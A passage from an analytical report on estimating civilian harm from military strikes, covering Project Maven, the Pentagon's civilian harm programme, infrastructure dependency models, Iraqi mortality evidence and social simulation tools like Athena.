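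Some of the increase in strikes could still be due to Maven, whose purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If it did help US forces find more people to attack, it could have raised the total number of civilian deaths even if each strike was no more harmful than before. To detect this, a study would have to measure total deaths as well as accuracy per strike, and separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules.

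A better design would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened in the same way but the military did not start using Maven. If harm per strike rose by a similar amount in both, the rules would be the more likely cause. The most direct test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country under the same rules, but only the military could supply the records.

The results would not necessarily apply to today's system in any case. Manson reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not describe Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which suggests that the military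 also supervised the early trials less closely. Palantir, which joined the project after Google left in 2018, responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published part of its reply contains no figures.

### The US civilian harm programme

The Pentagon had begun to build an organisation that could have answered some of these questions. In 2022 it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to Penn CERL (2025), an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the plan had these main parts. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would lead analysis and training for the whole department, civilian harm assessment cells would examine reported harm, and specialist officers would bring civilian harm into ordinary planning.

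The plan also created civilian environment teams. The civilian environment includes civilians and the services they depend on, and the plan treats protecting and restoring this environment as a key factor in planning. Such a team could have told planners that the substation also supplies the hospital.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (December 2023) turned the plan into standing policy. It applies to military operations in which the use of force can harm civilians, with exceptions such as detention. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* calls it the most expansive military policy of its kind so far, but objects that it does not address displacement. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International criticised it for requiring investigators to interview witnesses and survivors only "to the extent reasonably practical". Interviews matter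 especially for indirect harm, because a doctor or a relative is more likely to know why a patient died than drone footage is to show it.

The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that slow hiring, missed deadlines and inadequate guidance from the programme's steering committee had kept the department from carrying out the plan in full even before anyone proposed cutting it. In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the army both proposed major changes to the programme. By May 2026 the department's secretary had not announced a decision, but parts of the department had already stopped funding the programme's data platform, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the staff had left or moved to other work. The Center had also lost personnel and leaders. The inspector general warned that the department may therefore be failing to comply with its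 own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. A full team might have questioned the old database entry. But with more than 1,000 targets to approve in a few days, or over 100 per person, even ten people could have examined only some of them closely.

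The Department of War (2026) gives a more favourable account in its annual report on the Center, stating that it maintained its policies on civilian harm and kept the Center operating, within the army, through September 2025. This does not contradict the inspector general, since a centre can stay open after losing much of its staff. Congress has written the Center into law and requires an annual public report on it, but the reporting requirement does not guarantee that the Center has enough staff.

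The loss of the shared platform for data on civilian harm may matter most for checking how well casualty estimates are calibrated. Analysts would need to match each estimate with the later findings about who died, across every command. Without the platform, they would probably have to collect the records command by command.

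## Modelling the loss of power, water and medical care

To estimate how many patients would die after a strike on the substation, planners have to trace a chain of events. The strike damages a component, such as a transformer, and the power goes out. Services that depend on electricity fail, people go without water or treatment, and some of them fall ill or die. Each step requires different data, much of which only utility engineers, hospital staff and health officials have.

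| Link in the chain | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Damaged component | Which parts the weapon would wreck, what spares exist and how long repairs take |
| Lost service | Which buildings the component supplies, and whether another line could supply them |
| Dependent services | Which pumps and clinics need the power, and how much fuel and water they have in store |
| People affected | How many people use each service, how many are very young or ill, and where else they can go |
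| Illness and death | Normal death rates, and how they change when people lose the service |

An error early in the causal chain carries through to the final estimate. If the map connects a hospital to the wrong substation, the estimate will be wrong even if the medical data are perfect.

### The inoperability input-output model

Input-output analysis began in economics. Wassily Leontief used it to calculate how a change in one industry affects the others, and the engineers Haimes and Jiang adapted it to infrastructure in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001). Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, gives the basic equation:

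q = Aq + c

- q lists the inoperability of each service, which is the share of its normal output that it has lost.
- c lists the losses that the attack causes directly.
- A is a table of dependencies. An entry of 0.8 for water's dependence on power means that a complete loss of power would cost the water service 80 per cent of its output.

Suppose the strike removes 60 per cent of the town's power. Water depends on power by 0.8, and the hospital depends on power by 0.3 and on water by 0.5. (These figures and the later ones for the town are invented.)

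Power: 0.6

Water: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Hospital: (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.48) = 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42

The hospital loses 42 per cent of its normal output, which does not mean that 42 per cent of its patients die. More than half of the loss is caused by disruption to the water supply. *The impact of explosive weapons on urban services* (Zeitoun and Talhami, 2017) explains that damage to a substation can halt a town's drinking water, and the operating theatre may then be unable to sterilise its instruments. A planner who checked only whether the hospital had a generator would miss its dependence on water.

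Services can also depend on each other in a loop. A power grid needs a communications network for monitoring and control, and the network needs power. If the grid's dependence on the network is 0.1 and the network's dependence on the grid is 0.8, each trip around the loop adds a power loss equal to 8 per cent of the one before. The total power loss becomes 0.6 / (1 − 0.08), or about 65 per cent, and the hospital's loss rises to 46 per cent.

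For a larger system, a computer can solve all the equations at once. With the direct damage entered as c, the solution in *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) is

q = (I − A)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The losses settle at this value only if they shrink with each trip around the loops.

Haimes acknowledges that the basic model is static and linear and leaves out substitution. In a linear model, doubling the loss of water always doubles the damage. But a hospital might postpone routine operations in a small shortage and close its intensive care unit only in a severe one. Leaving out substitution matters because families without piped water may buy it from a tanker. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes an alternative, the computable general equilibrium model, which can include both substitution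 and non-linear effects. Such models come from the study of market economies, though, and a besieged town may have no working market for water or fuel.

### Outage length and backup supplies

The basic equation does not include time, but a patient may survive an hour without power and die after a day. Haimes describes a dynamic version that adds the recovery time of each sector. In one of his case studies, a high-altitude nuclear explosion damages electronics across the north-eastern United States, and restoring power in 30 days instead of 60 reduces the economic loss by $12 billion.

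In the town, suppose the hospital's generator has fuel for two days and the reservoir holds water for one.

| Day | Power lost | Water lost | Hospital output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 3 onwards, until repair | 60% | 48% | 42% |

The hospital loses 0.24 + (3 × 0.42) = 1.5 days of normal work in a five-day outage. If engineers restore the power after two days, it loses only 0.24 of a day, but if they need three weeks it loses 8.2 days. The three-week outage lasts about ten times as long as the two-day one but causes 34 times the loss, because the stored fuel and water help only at the start.

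If each lost day of hospital work leads to four deaths, about one person dies in the two-day outage, six in the five-day outage and 33 in the three-week outage. The strike cuts the town's power by 60 per cent in all three cases, so planners need to know the repair time as well as the damage.

Stored supplies can also run out everywhere at once. *Vulnerability of multilayer network systems to system-wide lesions* (2025) reports that missile strikes on Ukrainian oil depots in the spring and summer of 2022 led to fuel shortages across the country. A planner who assumes lorries will refill the generator after two days may be wrong if another unit in the same campaign is bombing fuel depots.

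### How uncertainty grows along the chain

Planners will rarely know any of these numbers exactly. Suppose they think that:

- the power loss is between 50 and 70 per cent;
- water depends on power by 0.6 to 1.0;
- the hospital depends on power by 0.2 to 0.4 and on water by 0.3 to 0.7;
- the outage will last 3 to 10 days;
- each lost day of hospital work costs 2 to 6 lives.

Leaving out the generator and the reservoir to keep the calculation short, the estimates are:

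| Quantity | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Water lost | 30% | 48% | 70% |
| Hospital output lost | 19% | 42% | 77% |
| Deaths | 1 | 8 | 46 |

The highest figure for deaths is about 40 times the lowest, compared with 1.4 times for power. A commander who saw only the central estimate of eight deaths would not know the range was so wide.

The extremes are unlikely because they require every input to be at its lowest or highest value at the same time. Planners could instead have a computer draw each input at random thousands of times and report the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of the results. This range would be narrower if the errors in the inputs were independent, but they may not be. One outdated survey of the town could understate both the pumps' need for electricity and the number of patients.

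The same calculation can show which facts are worth finding out. If an engineer spent a few hours checking on spare transformers and established that repairs would take five days, the estimate would narrow from 1–46 deaths to 2–23, though the uncertainty would still be large.

### Where the dependency figures come from

Haimes builds his model on US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others. These accounts are detailed and regularly updated, but they measure purchases in money. A hospital might spend 2 per cent of its budget on electricity and still be unable to operate without it. In his study of a high-altitude explosion, power takes 60 days to recover, and the harm to health services appears as $94 million in lost earnings and 2,448 affected workers. He says his case studies concern large financial effects "as opposed to life or death".

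National or regional averages are also a poor guide to any one hospital. Haimes warns that averages can hide risks concentrated in a small area, and describes a regional version of the model to address this. A strike planner would need far more detail than the regional version provides, including which cable powers the hospital's operating theatre.

Some simulations let users set how much each type of infrastructure depends on another. In *IIVA* (2022), users do this with a table of weights, and the program repeats the calculation to represent several days without service. Users can vary the weights to see how much the results change, but this does not show which weights are correct.

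A more detailed map helps only up to a point. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) models individual parts of the power and communications networks as working normally, working at a reduced level or failed. It warns that a network's layout can be misleading on its own, because the way the systems operate also affects how failures spread. For example, a map might show two power lines to the hospital when the grid operator has kept one switched off for years.

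Field measurements could supply better figures. *Understanding the Reverberating Effects of Explosive Weapons* (Wille and Borrie, 2016), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that records of indirect harm were scattered among separate subjects, such as children and health care, with no standard method for combining them. UNIDIR has since published lists of indicators for measuring this harm. One of these, *Second Menu of Indicators to Measure the Reverberating Effects on Civilians* (Malaret Baldo and Batault, 2023), covers water, sanitation and hygiene, food security, environmental damage and economic opportunities. *Understanding Civilian Harm from the Indirect or Reverberating Effects* (Morais Figueiredo and Young, 2024) reports on a UNIDIR workshop about how states could collect the data that the 2022 Political Declaration calls for.

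A model needs indicators of past harm to estimate future harm. Suppose monitors find that a town lost 60 per cent of its power and 48 per cent of its water after a strike. Dividing 0.48 by 0.6 gives 0.8 as the water supply's dependence on power. But if a burst main caused 12 of the 48 percentage points, the power loss caused only 36, and the dependence is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. Monitors therefore have to record the causes of a loss as well as its size, and they need figures from before the strike for comparison.

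### What water engineers learn from damaged cities

Zeitoun, a former water engineer, and Talhami, who advises the ICRC on water, draw on experience of keeping services running in places such as Gaza, Iraq and Syria. They divide a service into upstream parts that produce the supply (such as a power plant), midstream parts that store it or carry it in bulk (such as a substation) and downstream parts that deliver it to users (such as a street transformer). Damage usually affects more people the further upstream it is.

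How long the disruption lasts depends mainly on the condition of the service before the attack. A city with spare equipment, trained staff and alternative sources of water can recover quickly. The same damage could disrupt service for months in a city that has already used up its spares. Zeitoun and Talhami conclude that planners can foresee these effects better than many people think, because engineers can usually identify the most important equipment. They propose putting specialised engineers in the teams that plan strikes.

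This proposal would cost little and would supply many of the facts that the chain needs. But Zeitoun and Talhami's evidence consists of case records and professional experience, and they do not report how accurately engineers predict the effects of a strike. They also rate the expected length of disruption for different combinations of spare capacity, preparedness and position in the network, but some of the ratings in their January 2017 draft contradict their argument. For example, when an upstream strike hits a well-prepared service, the disruption is rated as longer with high spare capacity than with medium. Planners could use the ratings as a checklist, but shouldn't put them into a formula.

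### Improvised repairs and repeated strikes

Repairs affect every later link in the chain and are hard to forecast. Zeitoun and Talhami report that crews can sometimes set up temporary water tanks within hours or days, while a pumping station may take months or more than a year to restore if the pumps have to come from abroad. Most temporary tanks hold no more than 95 cubic metres. A tank of that size replaces about a fifth of a neighbourhood reservoir of 500 cubic metres, but only 2 per cent of a reservoir of 5,000 cubic metres, which serves about 250,000 people.

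Restored water may also be unsafe. In Iraq, operators had to use chlorine tablets in treatment plants designed for chlorine gas, so nobody could be sure the treatment worked. A model that measured only the volume of water would record a full recovery while people continued to fall ill.

Geairon warns that planners may not know about improvised repairs. This can make their forecast of harm too high or too low. If residents connect the hospital to a private generator unknown to the planners, fewer patients die than forecast. But if half the town drinks from an unrecorded well with an electric pump, a power cut leaves more people without water than forecast. A standard safety margin would not correct both errors, so planners need recent information about how people get power and water.

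Repeated strikes create a further problem. Zeitoun and Talhami describe a treatment plant that normally runs four of its six main pumps and keeps two in reserve. An attack that damages three pumps cuts the maximum supply by a quarter. The remaining three then have to run without rest and are likely to break down early, which could stop the whole service.

Now suppose three separate strikes each destroy two of the six pumps. The first leaves four, so the supply stays the same. The second halves it, and the third ends it. If planners assess every strike as though all six pumps were working, they will predict no loss each time, and the town will end up with no water. Updating the model after each strike would prevent this mistake, but planners would also have to account for damage by other units and for ordinary breakdowns. Zeitoun (2018), in *The Impact of Armed Conflict on Urban Water Services*,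 calls cumulative effects the most difficult kind to deal with.

### Geairon's case for simulation

Geairon proposes using AI to combine much of this work in one tool, which would model the load on the grid, simulate different outages and add data on which civilian services depend on the grid.

She applies the same idea to telecommunications. Armed forces and ambulance crews may use the same network, and the harm from disabling it can vary greatly with time and circumstances. For example, an attack during an evacuation might keep people from receiving instructions they need, while the same attack a week later might do less harm. A simulation could compare the harm on the two dates, which a fixed list of protected sites cannot do.

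Geairon's analogy with civilian infrastructure models makes the technical side plausible, at least for the early links. But grid operators know their own equipment and can check their forecasts against frequent ordinary faults. An attacker has to infer the enemy's grid from outside, and bombing may damage many components at once in combinations that never occur in peacetime. Geairon does not report a test of such a tool in war.

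AI could still help with parts of the task, such as finding substations in satellite images or running thousands of outage scenarios in minutes, but analysts would need data on fuel stocks and patients. Geairon also wants armed forces to document how they interpreted and weighed a tool's output, so that others can review the decision later. Analysts could use the same records to check the predictions.

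### Iraq after the 1991 bombing

The best-known evidence on deaths from lost services comes from Iraq, where a US-led coalition bombed power stations in early 1991. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) reports a survey by an international team of health professionals working independently of the Iraqi authorities. They interviewed women in 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households and recorded the births of 16,076 children, 768 of whom had died. After the war began, children under five died at 3.2 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). The team estimated that more than 46,900 additional children died between January and August 1991.

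The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty about what caused the deaths. The team attributed the increase to the war and trade sanctions together. The sanctions had begun in August 1990, and uprisings and their suppression followed the war, so power cuts, hunger and violence overlapped.

The death rate rose to 1.7 times its earlier level in Baghdad, 3.4 times in the south and 5.3 times in the north. If power cuts had been the main cause, Baghdad, a large city that relied on pumped water, would probably have had one of the biggest increases. Its smaller rise could mean that fighting and displacement killed many children elsewhere, or that engineers restored the capital's services first. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how long each district went without power and water.

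Estimates of the increase also depend on the death rate before the war. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), the report of an international study team, gives 27.8 deaths per 1,000 live births in January–August 1990 and 104.4 in the same months of 1991. *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq* (Blacker, Jones and Ali, 2003) gives about 63 for 1986–90 and 118 for 1991. The 1991 rates are fairly close, though they cover different months. The first report's figures imply that mortality nearly quadrupled and the second's that it nearly doubled, mainly because their pre-war rates differ.

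The disagreement is larger for the years after 1991. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts two estimates of the additional deaths. Blacker and his co-authors estimated 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98, with 95 per cent certainty, while Mason and colleagues found no more than 68,000 for 1991–96. The first estimate averages at least 47,500 deaths a year and the second at most about 11,300. *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999) had already noted disagreement over the size of the increase, its causes and who was responsible.

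The high estimate has lost much of its support. It relied on household surveys from 1999. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded from later surveys that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data and that child mortality had not risen greatly under sanctions. A short rise in 1991 could still have occurred, since averages over several years can hide it. But the stated 95 per cent certainty was misleading, because a confidence interval does not account for falsified answers.

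This makes Iraq a weak test for a model of indirect harm. One model might attribute 40,000 of the 46,900 deaths to lost power and the rest to sanctions, and another might do the opposite. Both would match the total, but their forecasts for a strike on a country without sanctions would be very different. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte took a more useful approach in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties* (1993), sorting the additional deaths of 1991 into five categories, including direct and indirect effects of the war and the violence that followed it. Her results still depend on how many deaths she assumed would have occurred in peacetime, and *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* notes that estimates for this war vary widely.

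### Ukraine and Yemen

There is better evidence from Ukraine on the first links of the chain. *Vulnerability of multilayer network systems to system-wide lesions* reports that attacks on the energy system in 2022–24 led to scheduled blackouts for almost all electricity consumers. In scheduled blackouts, the operator shares out the shortage by cutting off different areas in turn. A model that only traced the lines from each destroyed substation would therefore wrongly predict that some districts would be dark all day and others unaffected.

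The operator's choices can also change the number of deaths. If the town's operator keeps the hospital connected while cutting power to homes, the hospital might lose much less than the 18 points the equation assigns to power, but people who use medical equipment at home might be in more danger. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing blackout schedules with hospital and death records, if they also accounted for injuries from the attacks and people who had fled.

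The evidence from Yemen is mostly about the last step, from failed services to disease. *Explosive Weapons and the 2030 Agenda* links the country's cholera epidemic to the collapse of the water and sanitation system after years of conflict, and to wartime disruption of health services, which weakened the response. Both explanations are plausible, since cholera spreads through contaminated water and prompt treatment saves most patients. But they do not show how many cases resulted from air strikes, or from any one strike. The water system was under strain before the war, and fuel shortages and unpaid staff could have caused some of the same failures.

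Comparing districts could help. If cholera rose more where strikes had disabled pumping stations than in similar districts where the stations still worked, the damage would be a more likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for infected people moving between districts, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

### Testing a model on past strikes

No armed force appears to have published a back-test of a model that predicts deaths from lost services. Without one, nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether, when a model estimates eight patient deaths, the actual number is usually close to eight or could be anything from none to 50. Secret tests may exist, and the lack of a public one doesn't show that the models are wrong.

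As with casualty estimates, a fair test would include strikes for which the model predicted no harm. It would use only the information planners had before each strike. Analysts would check each step of the forecast against the actual outages, water supplies, illnesses and deaths, because two errors can cancel out. If the model predicts a ten-day outage with two deaths a day, and the real outage lasts five days with four deaths a day, the total of 20 deaths is correct, but the next forecast could still be far too high or too low.

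The model should also have to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that every building on the damaged line loses power for a week. If it were no more accurate, its extra detail would mainly make planners overconfident.

Satellites can show which districts go dark at night, so the first links in the causal chain may be testable during a war. The later links are harder to test because hospitals on the other side hold the death records needed to check the attacker's predictions. A full test may have to wait until the war is over.

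## Models that predict political effects

After a strike, townspeople may stop passing on information, or an allied government may withdraw the use of an airfield. Planners have no evidence for predicting these political effects that is comparable to the cables and fuel stocks an engineer can inspect to judge whether a hospital will lose power. US forces rely mainly on senior officials to judge political effects, though researchers have spent decades trying to predict them, increasingly with computer simulations of whole populations.

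### The sensitive-target review

Officials in Washington review a target as "sensitive" if the strike's casualty estimate is above the threshold. Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a regional commander also marks a target as sensitive when the expected political consequences or other adverse effects exceed limits set for the operation. A strike with a casualty estimate of zero may therefore need the review, for example if planners cannot keep the weapon's effects from crossing a national border.

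Commanders can also take the milder step of putting a valid target on a restricted list for political reasons. They record the reason, the permitted effects and who may approve an attack. The substation could go on this list with a note that pilots may hit only the branch line.

Staff can compare a worksheet's casualty estimate with a numerical threshold, but whether a strike crosses a political threshold depends on somebody's opinion of what will happen. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, notes that regional commanders typically set the criteria for sensitive targets. The commander who wants a strike may therefore also have set the criteria for referring it to Washington. If that commander doesn't notice a political risk, officials higher up may not look for it.

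More is publicly known about the review of counterterrorism strikes, which had its own procedure. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) describes the rules President Obama approved in 2013. Lawyers examined each plan before it went to a committee with members from the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the National Counterterrorism Center. The plan had to include legal, tactical and policy reasons for the strike and specify how long the authority to act would last. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, the task force also needed approval for the strike itself from the regional command, the US ambassador and the CIA station chief in the country concerned.

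An ambassador may know things that a target file is unlikely to contain, such as that the host government faces an election next month or has privately threatened to close an airfield. When Washington delegates approval to a military commander, these facts inform the decision only if the commander asks for them. Delegation also makes it harder to judge the combined political effect of strikes, because ten commanders could each approve a strike with minor political consequences, and the allied government would have to answer to its voters for all ten.

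Delegation saves time, and an officer who has spent a year in the town may understand it better than a committee in Washington. The United States does not appear to have published any comparison of reviewers' predictions with what actually happened, so nobody outside government can tell whether the officer or the committee predicts political effects more accurately.

### Effects-based operations

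In the 1990s and early 2000s, some American officers tried to make such predictions a regular part of planning. In effects-based operations, planners start from the change they want in the enemy's behaviour and work backwards to the actions that should cause it. US Joint Forces Command, which developed military concepts and training, promoted a version in which analysts drew the enemy's political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems as one network of nodes and links. The substation might be linked to the headquarters, the town's factories and the governor who depends on the factory owners. An analyst could then look for the node whose loss would put the most pressure on the governor.

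General James Mattis took over the command in 2007 and ended this work with a memorandum in August 2008. He argued that the approach assumed war was more predictable than it is, required knowledge of the enemy that no staff could obtain, and could not be used to predict how leaders and societies would react. He also cited assessments that Israel performed poorly in Lebanon in 2006 partly because it relied on these ideas. Two US Air Force officers, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, replied in 2009 that the approach had proven effective in combat.

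Mattis accepted that parts of the method were useful for targeting closed systems, where planners can measure the effects. The power grid is close to a closed system, since the same broken transformer will cut off the same cables every time. The governor's response to pressure is harder to predict, and could be to negotiate or to arrest the factory owners.

Mattis's argument is strong against a plan that works only if the governor gives in. It is weaker as a reason not to estimate political effects at all, because a commander who leaves them out still acts as though they were zero. Giving a rough range and admitting that it may be wrong would be compatible with most of what he wrote.

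### From COMPOEX to Athena

The Pentagon kept funding computer models of societies. Its research agency, DARPA, ran the Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Experimentation Program, or COMPOEX. In an evaluation for the Army Research Laboratory, Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber describe COMPOEX as a test of linked models at different levels of detail, which planners used with a tool for exploring their options. One contractor's component, described in NSI's *National Security Project*, simulated how a group of leaders makes decisions under social influence and outside intervention.

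More detail is public about Athena, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built for the US Army. *Athena in 2013 and Beyond* (Chamberlain and Duquette, 2013) describes the fourth version, which the army began using in October 2012. The model runs on a laptop, advances a week at a time and covers periods of three months to three years. It is meant to help analysts anticipate the consequences of operations in unstable countries, so they would be more likely to use it for a campaign than for a single strike.

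An analyst first divides a country into neighbourhoods, which may be as large as provinces, and fills them with civilian groups that share a religion, ethnicity or other trait. Political actors, such as a government or an insurgent leadership, control armed forces and aid organisations. Each actor has a list of tactics in order of priority. Every week the program goes down the list and carries out each tactic if its conditions are met and the actor has the resources for it.

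The program then updates the civilians' attitudes:

- **Satisfaction** runs from −100 to +100 on each of four concerns, such as physical safety. The average, weighted by how much the group cares about each concern, is its mood.
- **Cooperation** is the probability that a member of the group gives useful information to a particular armed force when asked.
- **Relationships** between groups run from enemies to friends. Each group also has a relationship with each actor, which starts from how far their beliefs agree and changes with blame and credit.

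Athena uses these attitudes and the forces present to calculate who controls each neighbourhood. It also records which events changed which attitudes, so an analyst can trace a fall in support to its cause.

### What a civilian death changes

When a strike kills civilians, Athena lowers their group's satisfaction by a fraction of the gap between its current level and the bottom of the scale. The effect then spreads to other groups. A multiplier based on each group's relationship with the victims sets the effect's direction and strength, and a second factor weakens it with distance. Experts chose the values in the real rules, but the values below are invented.

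Suppose three groups each start at +20 on safety, and a strike kills people in the first group. The rule moves the safety score a quarter of the way to the limit.

| Group | Calculation | New satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' group | 20 − (0.25 × 120) | −10 |
| Friends in a nearby district | 20 − (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 120) | +14 |
| Enemies in the same district | 20 + (0.25 × 80) | +40 |

The friends' change is smaller because the friendship is weak (0.5) and they live in another district (0.4). The enemies become more satisfied because, under Athena's rules, a group's enemies "cheer" its losses. A planner who looked only at the three groups' average would see it fall from 20 to about 15 and might miss how angry the first group had become.

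Cooperation changes in a similar way, and the rules often depend on whether civilians blame the armed force. If each fatal strike removes a fifth of the victims' group's cooperation with the attacker, cooperation falls from 55 per cent to 44, then 35, then 28. The first strike lowers it by 11 percentage points and the third by only 7. Athena normally displays words instead of numbers to avoid false precision, and it labels anything from 40 to 60 per cent "marginally cooperative", so the analyst would see no change after the first strike.

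In Athena 4, lower cooperation mainly means that the attacker gets less intelligence about insurgents, which affects how many fighters and bystanders die in later clashes. This can create a loop in which deaths reduce cooperation and poorer intelligence leads to more deaths. The model does not include recruitment, which Chamberlain and Duquette list as a possible addition and suggest may matter more than the number of insurgents killed. Without it, the model could show a strike weakening an armed group even if the group replaced its losses within a month.

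The Joint Non-Kinetic Effects Model (JNEM), an earlier JPL training simulation, limits the combined effect of similar events close together to that of the largest one. Ripley (2008), in *Converting the JNEM training aid to a forecasting tool*, explains that JNEM does this because people's capacity for horror can be saturated. The rule may be plausible for three bombs within minutes, but it would be risky in a targeting program. A program that used it to reduce political harm would score five similar strikes in one day as no worse than the largest one alone, and would recommend carrying them all out at once.

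### The substation in Athena

Athena 4 has no model of the electricity grid. It directly represents only services that need no infrastructure, so an analyst would have to enter a blackout by hand as a "situation" and specify its extent. Cerri and Sleevi got around this kind of limit by linking Athena to a communications simulator. They did this for an exercise set in a future war, to show how cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure could affect a country's finances, society and government. The attacks were fictional, so nobody could compare the results with a real population's reaction.

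For the services it does represent, Athena compares the level of service people receive with the levels they need and expect. Expectations move towards the actual level as people get used to it. If electricity followed the same rule, complaints about a long shortage would fade once supply met the town's basic needs, even if supply never returned to normal.

The larger difficulty is that Athena's rule assigns responsibility for bad services in a neighbourhood to whoever controls it. The enemy controls the town with the headquarters, so under this rule alone the blackout would reduce support for the enemy. That resembles the reasoning +972 Magazine's sources gave for Israel's "power targets". Other rules might also reduce support for the attacker, and the result would depend on the relative sizes experts had assigned to the two effects. Actual residents might blame the pilot, the enemy for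 putting a headquarters in their town, or both. The next section covers field studies of reactions to civilian deaths.

### What the army's studies reported

The army has used Athena for several studies. In *Integration of Information in Joint Operations Project*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) combined the simulation with research and expert interviews to study how American, Chinese and Russian messages might affect people in the Philippines and the eastern Mediterranean. They found that Filipino support for the United States rises when the US government openly discusses civil unrest at home, and that civilians are most likely to support the actors whose beliefs they share.

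The second finding may only restate an assumption that the simulation's developers built in. In Athena 4, a group's relationship with an actor begins with a calculation of how similar their beliefs are, and the version used in 2021 may have kept that rule. Messages raise a similar problem. The analyst enters the change in attitude that a message would produce if everything went perfectly, and the program reduces it when the message doesn't fit the audience's beliefs or fails to reach them. This makes it very unlikely that irrelevant messages would work best in the simulation.

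Other results are too vague to check. *CENTCOM Project Athena Final Study Report* (2020) concluded that Saudi Arabia's reform programme "could be at risk" if its leaders pursued it too aggressively. That would be true whether the reforms succeeded or collapsed. Researchers could score a more specific forecast against what happened, such as a 70 per cent probability that support would fall by at least ten points within a year.

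### How developers checked the models

Subject-matter experts examined Athena's rules and helped to set their values. This can remove obvious mistakes, but it mainly shows that the model matches the experts' views. Chamberlain and Duquette judged that validating the whole model was not feasible in the near future, because the phenomena it represents are poorly understood and too closely connected. They hoped at best to establish "credibility". The army's modelling office, TRADOC G-27, nevertheless calls Athena suitable for analysis and command tasks as well as training.

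Ripley, then a US Army major, asked whether JNEM could forecast a population's mood and found it structurally sound but unsuited to the task. Trainers set many of its starting values by judgement and could override the intelligence staff's figures to suit an exercise, and nobody used real outcomes to correct the equations. Those choices made sense for training, where commanders need a population that reacts plausibly, but a forecast also has to match what the real population does.

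He still thought a forecasting version was possible if it learned from events, as weather models learn from each day's observations. Weather forecasting, his own example, suggests that progress might be slow. Between 1985 and 1991, European forecasters expanded their weather model from over 800,000 variables to over 5 million. They had hoped to forecast two weeks ahead, but the extra detail extended their forecasts by only hours.

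Weather forecasters run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and planners could vary the inputs to an estimate of hospital deaths in much the same way. Athena is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, but analysts could vary its inputs too. This would not reveal a wrong rule, because if the rule on blame were backwards, all the runs could agree on a wrong result.

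Two wider reviews reached similarly cautious conclusions. The US National Research Council's *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation* (2008) found that the military often expected models to match the world more closely than they could. It also found that standard validation methods, designed for physical systems, did not suit models of people, and recommended judging each model by its intended use. *Priority Challenges for Social and Behavioral Research and Its Modeling* (2018), by Davis, O'Mahony and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, distinguished between describing a situation, explaining its causes, accounting for past events, helping people explore possibilities and predicting, and a model can do some of these well and others poorly.

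Despite both reviews, a staff might still use Athena as a reminder that a blackout affects the governor's support, which they could then investigate. To use its output to choose between the transformers and the branch line, they would need evidence that it predicts how the political effects of the two options differ.

### Why political predictions are hard to test

Models that predict the political effects of attacks are hard to test because the relevant cases, such as attacks on a substation that an ally's voters care about, are rare and happen under different political conditions. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that an ally will withdraw the use of an airfield in each of ten cases, and the ally does so in seven. If the true chance were 50 per cent each time, seven or more withdrawals would still occur about 17 per cent of the time. Ten cases are therefore too few to distinguish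 a 70 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance, even if the cases are comparable and independent.

Models that predict general instability have more cases to draw on, but their accuracy scores can mislead. DARPA's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), to which NSI also contributed, forecast coups, rebellions and other crises by country. Many of its forecasts were more than 90 per cent accurate in DARPA's trials. But if 3 of 150 countries have a coup in a year, a forecast of "no coup" for every country is 98 per cent accurate and misses all three. A forecast that a country has a 20 per cent risk of rebellion also doesn't help a strike planner without an estimate of how much the strike would change that risk.

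The people whose behavior is being forecast can respond to the strike and to what they think the attacker expects. The enemy might restore the hospital's power within hours and take the credit, or leave it without power and film the patients. In Athena, an actor can respond only with tactics the analyst has listed, so the forecast leaves out any response the analyst hasn't imagined. An enemy who learned that the attacker avoided politically damaging strikes could also put more headquarters beside hospitals.

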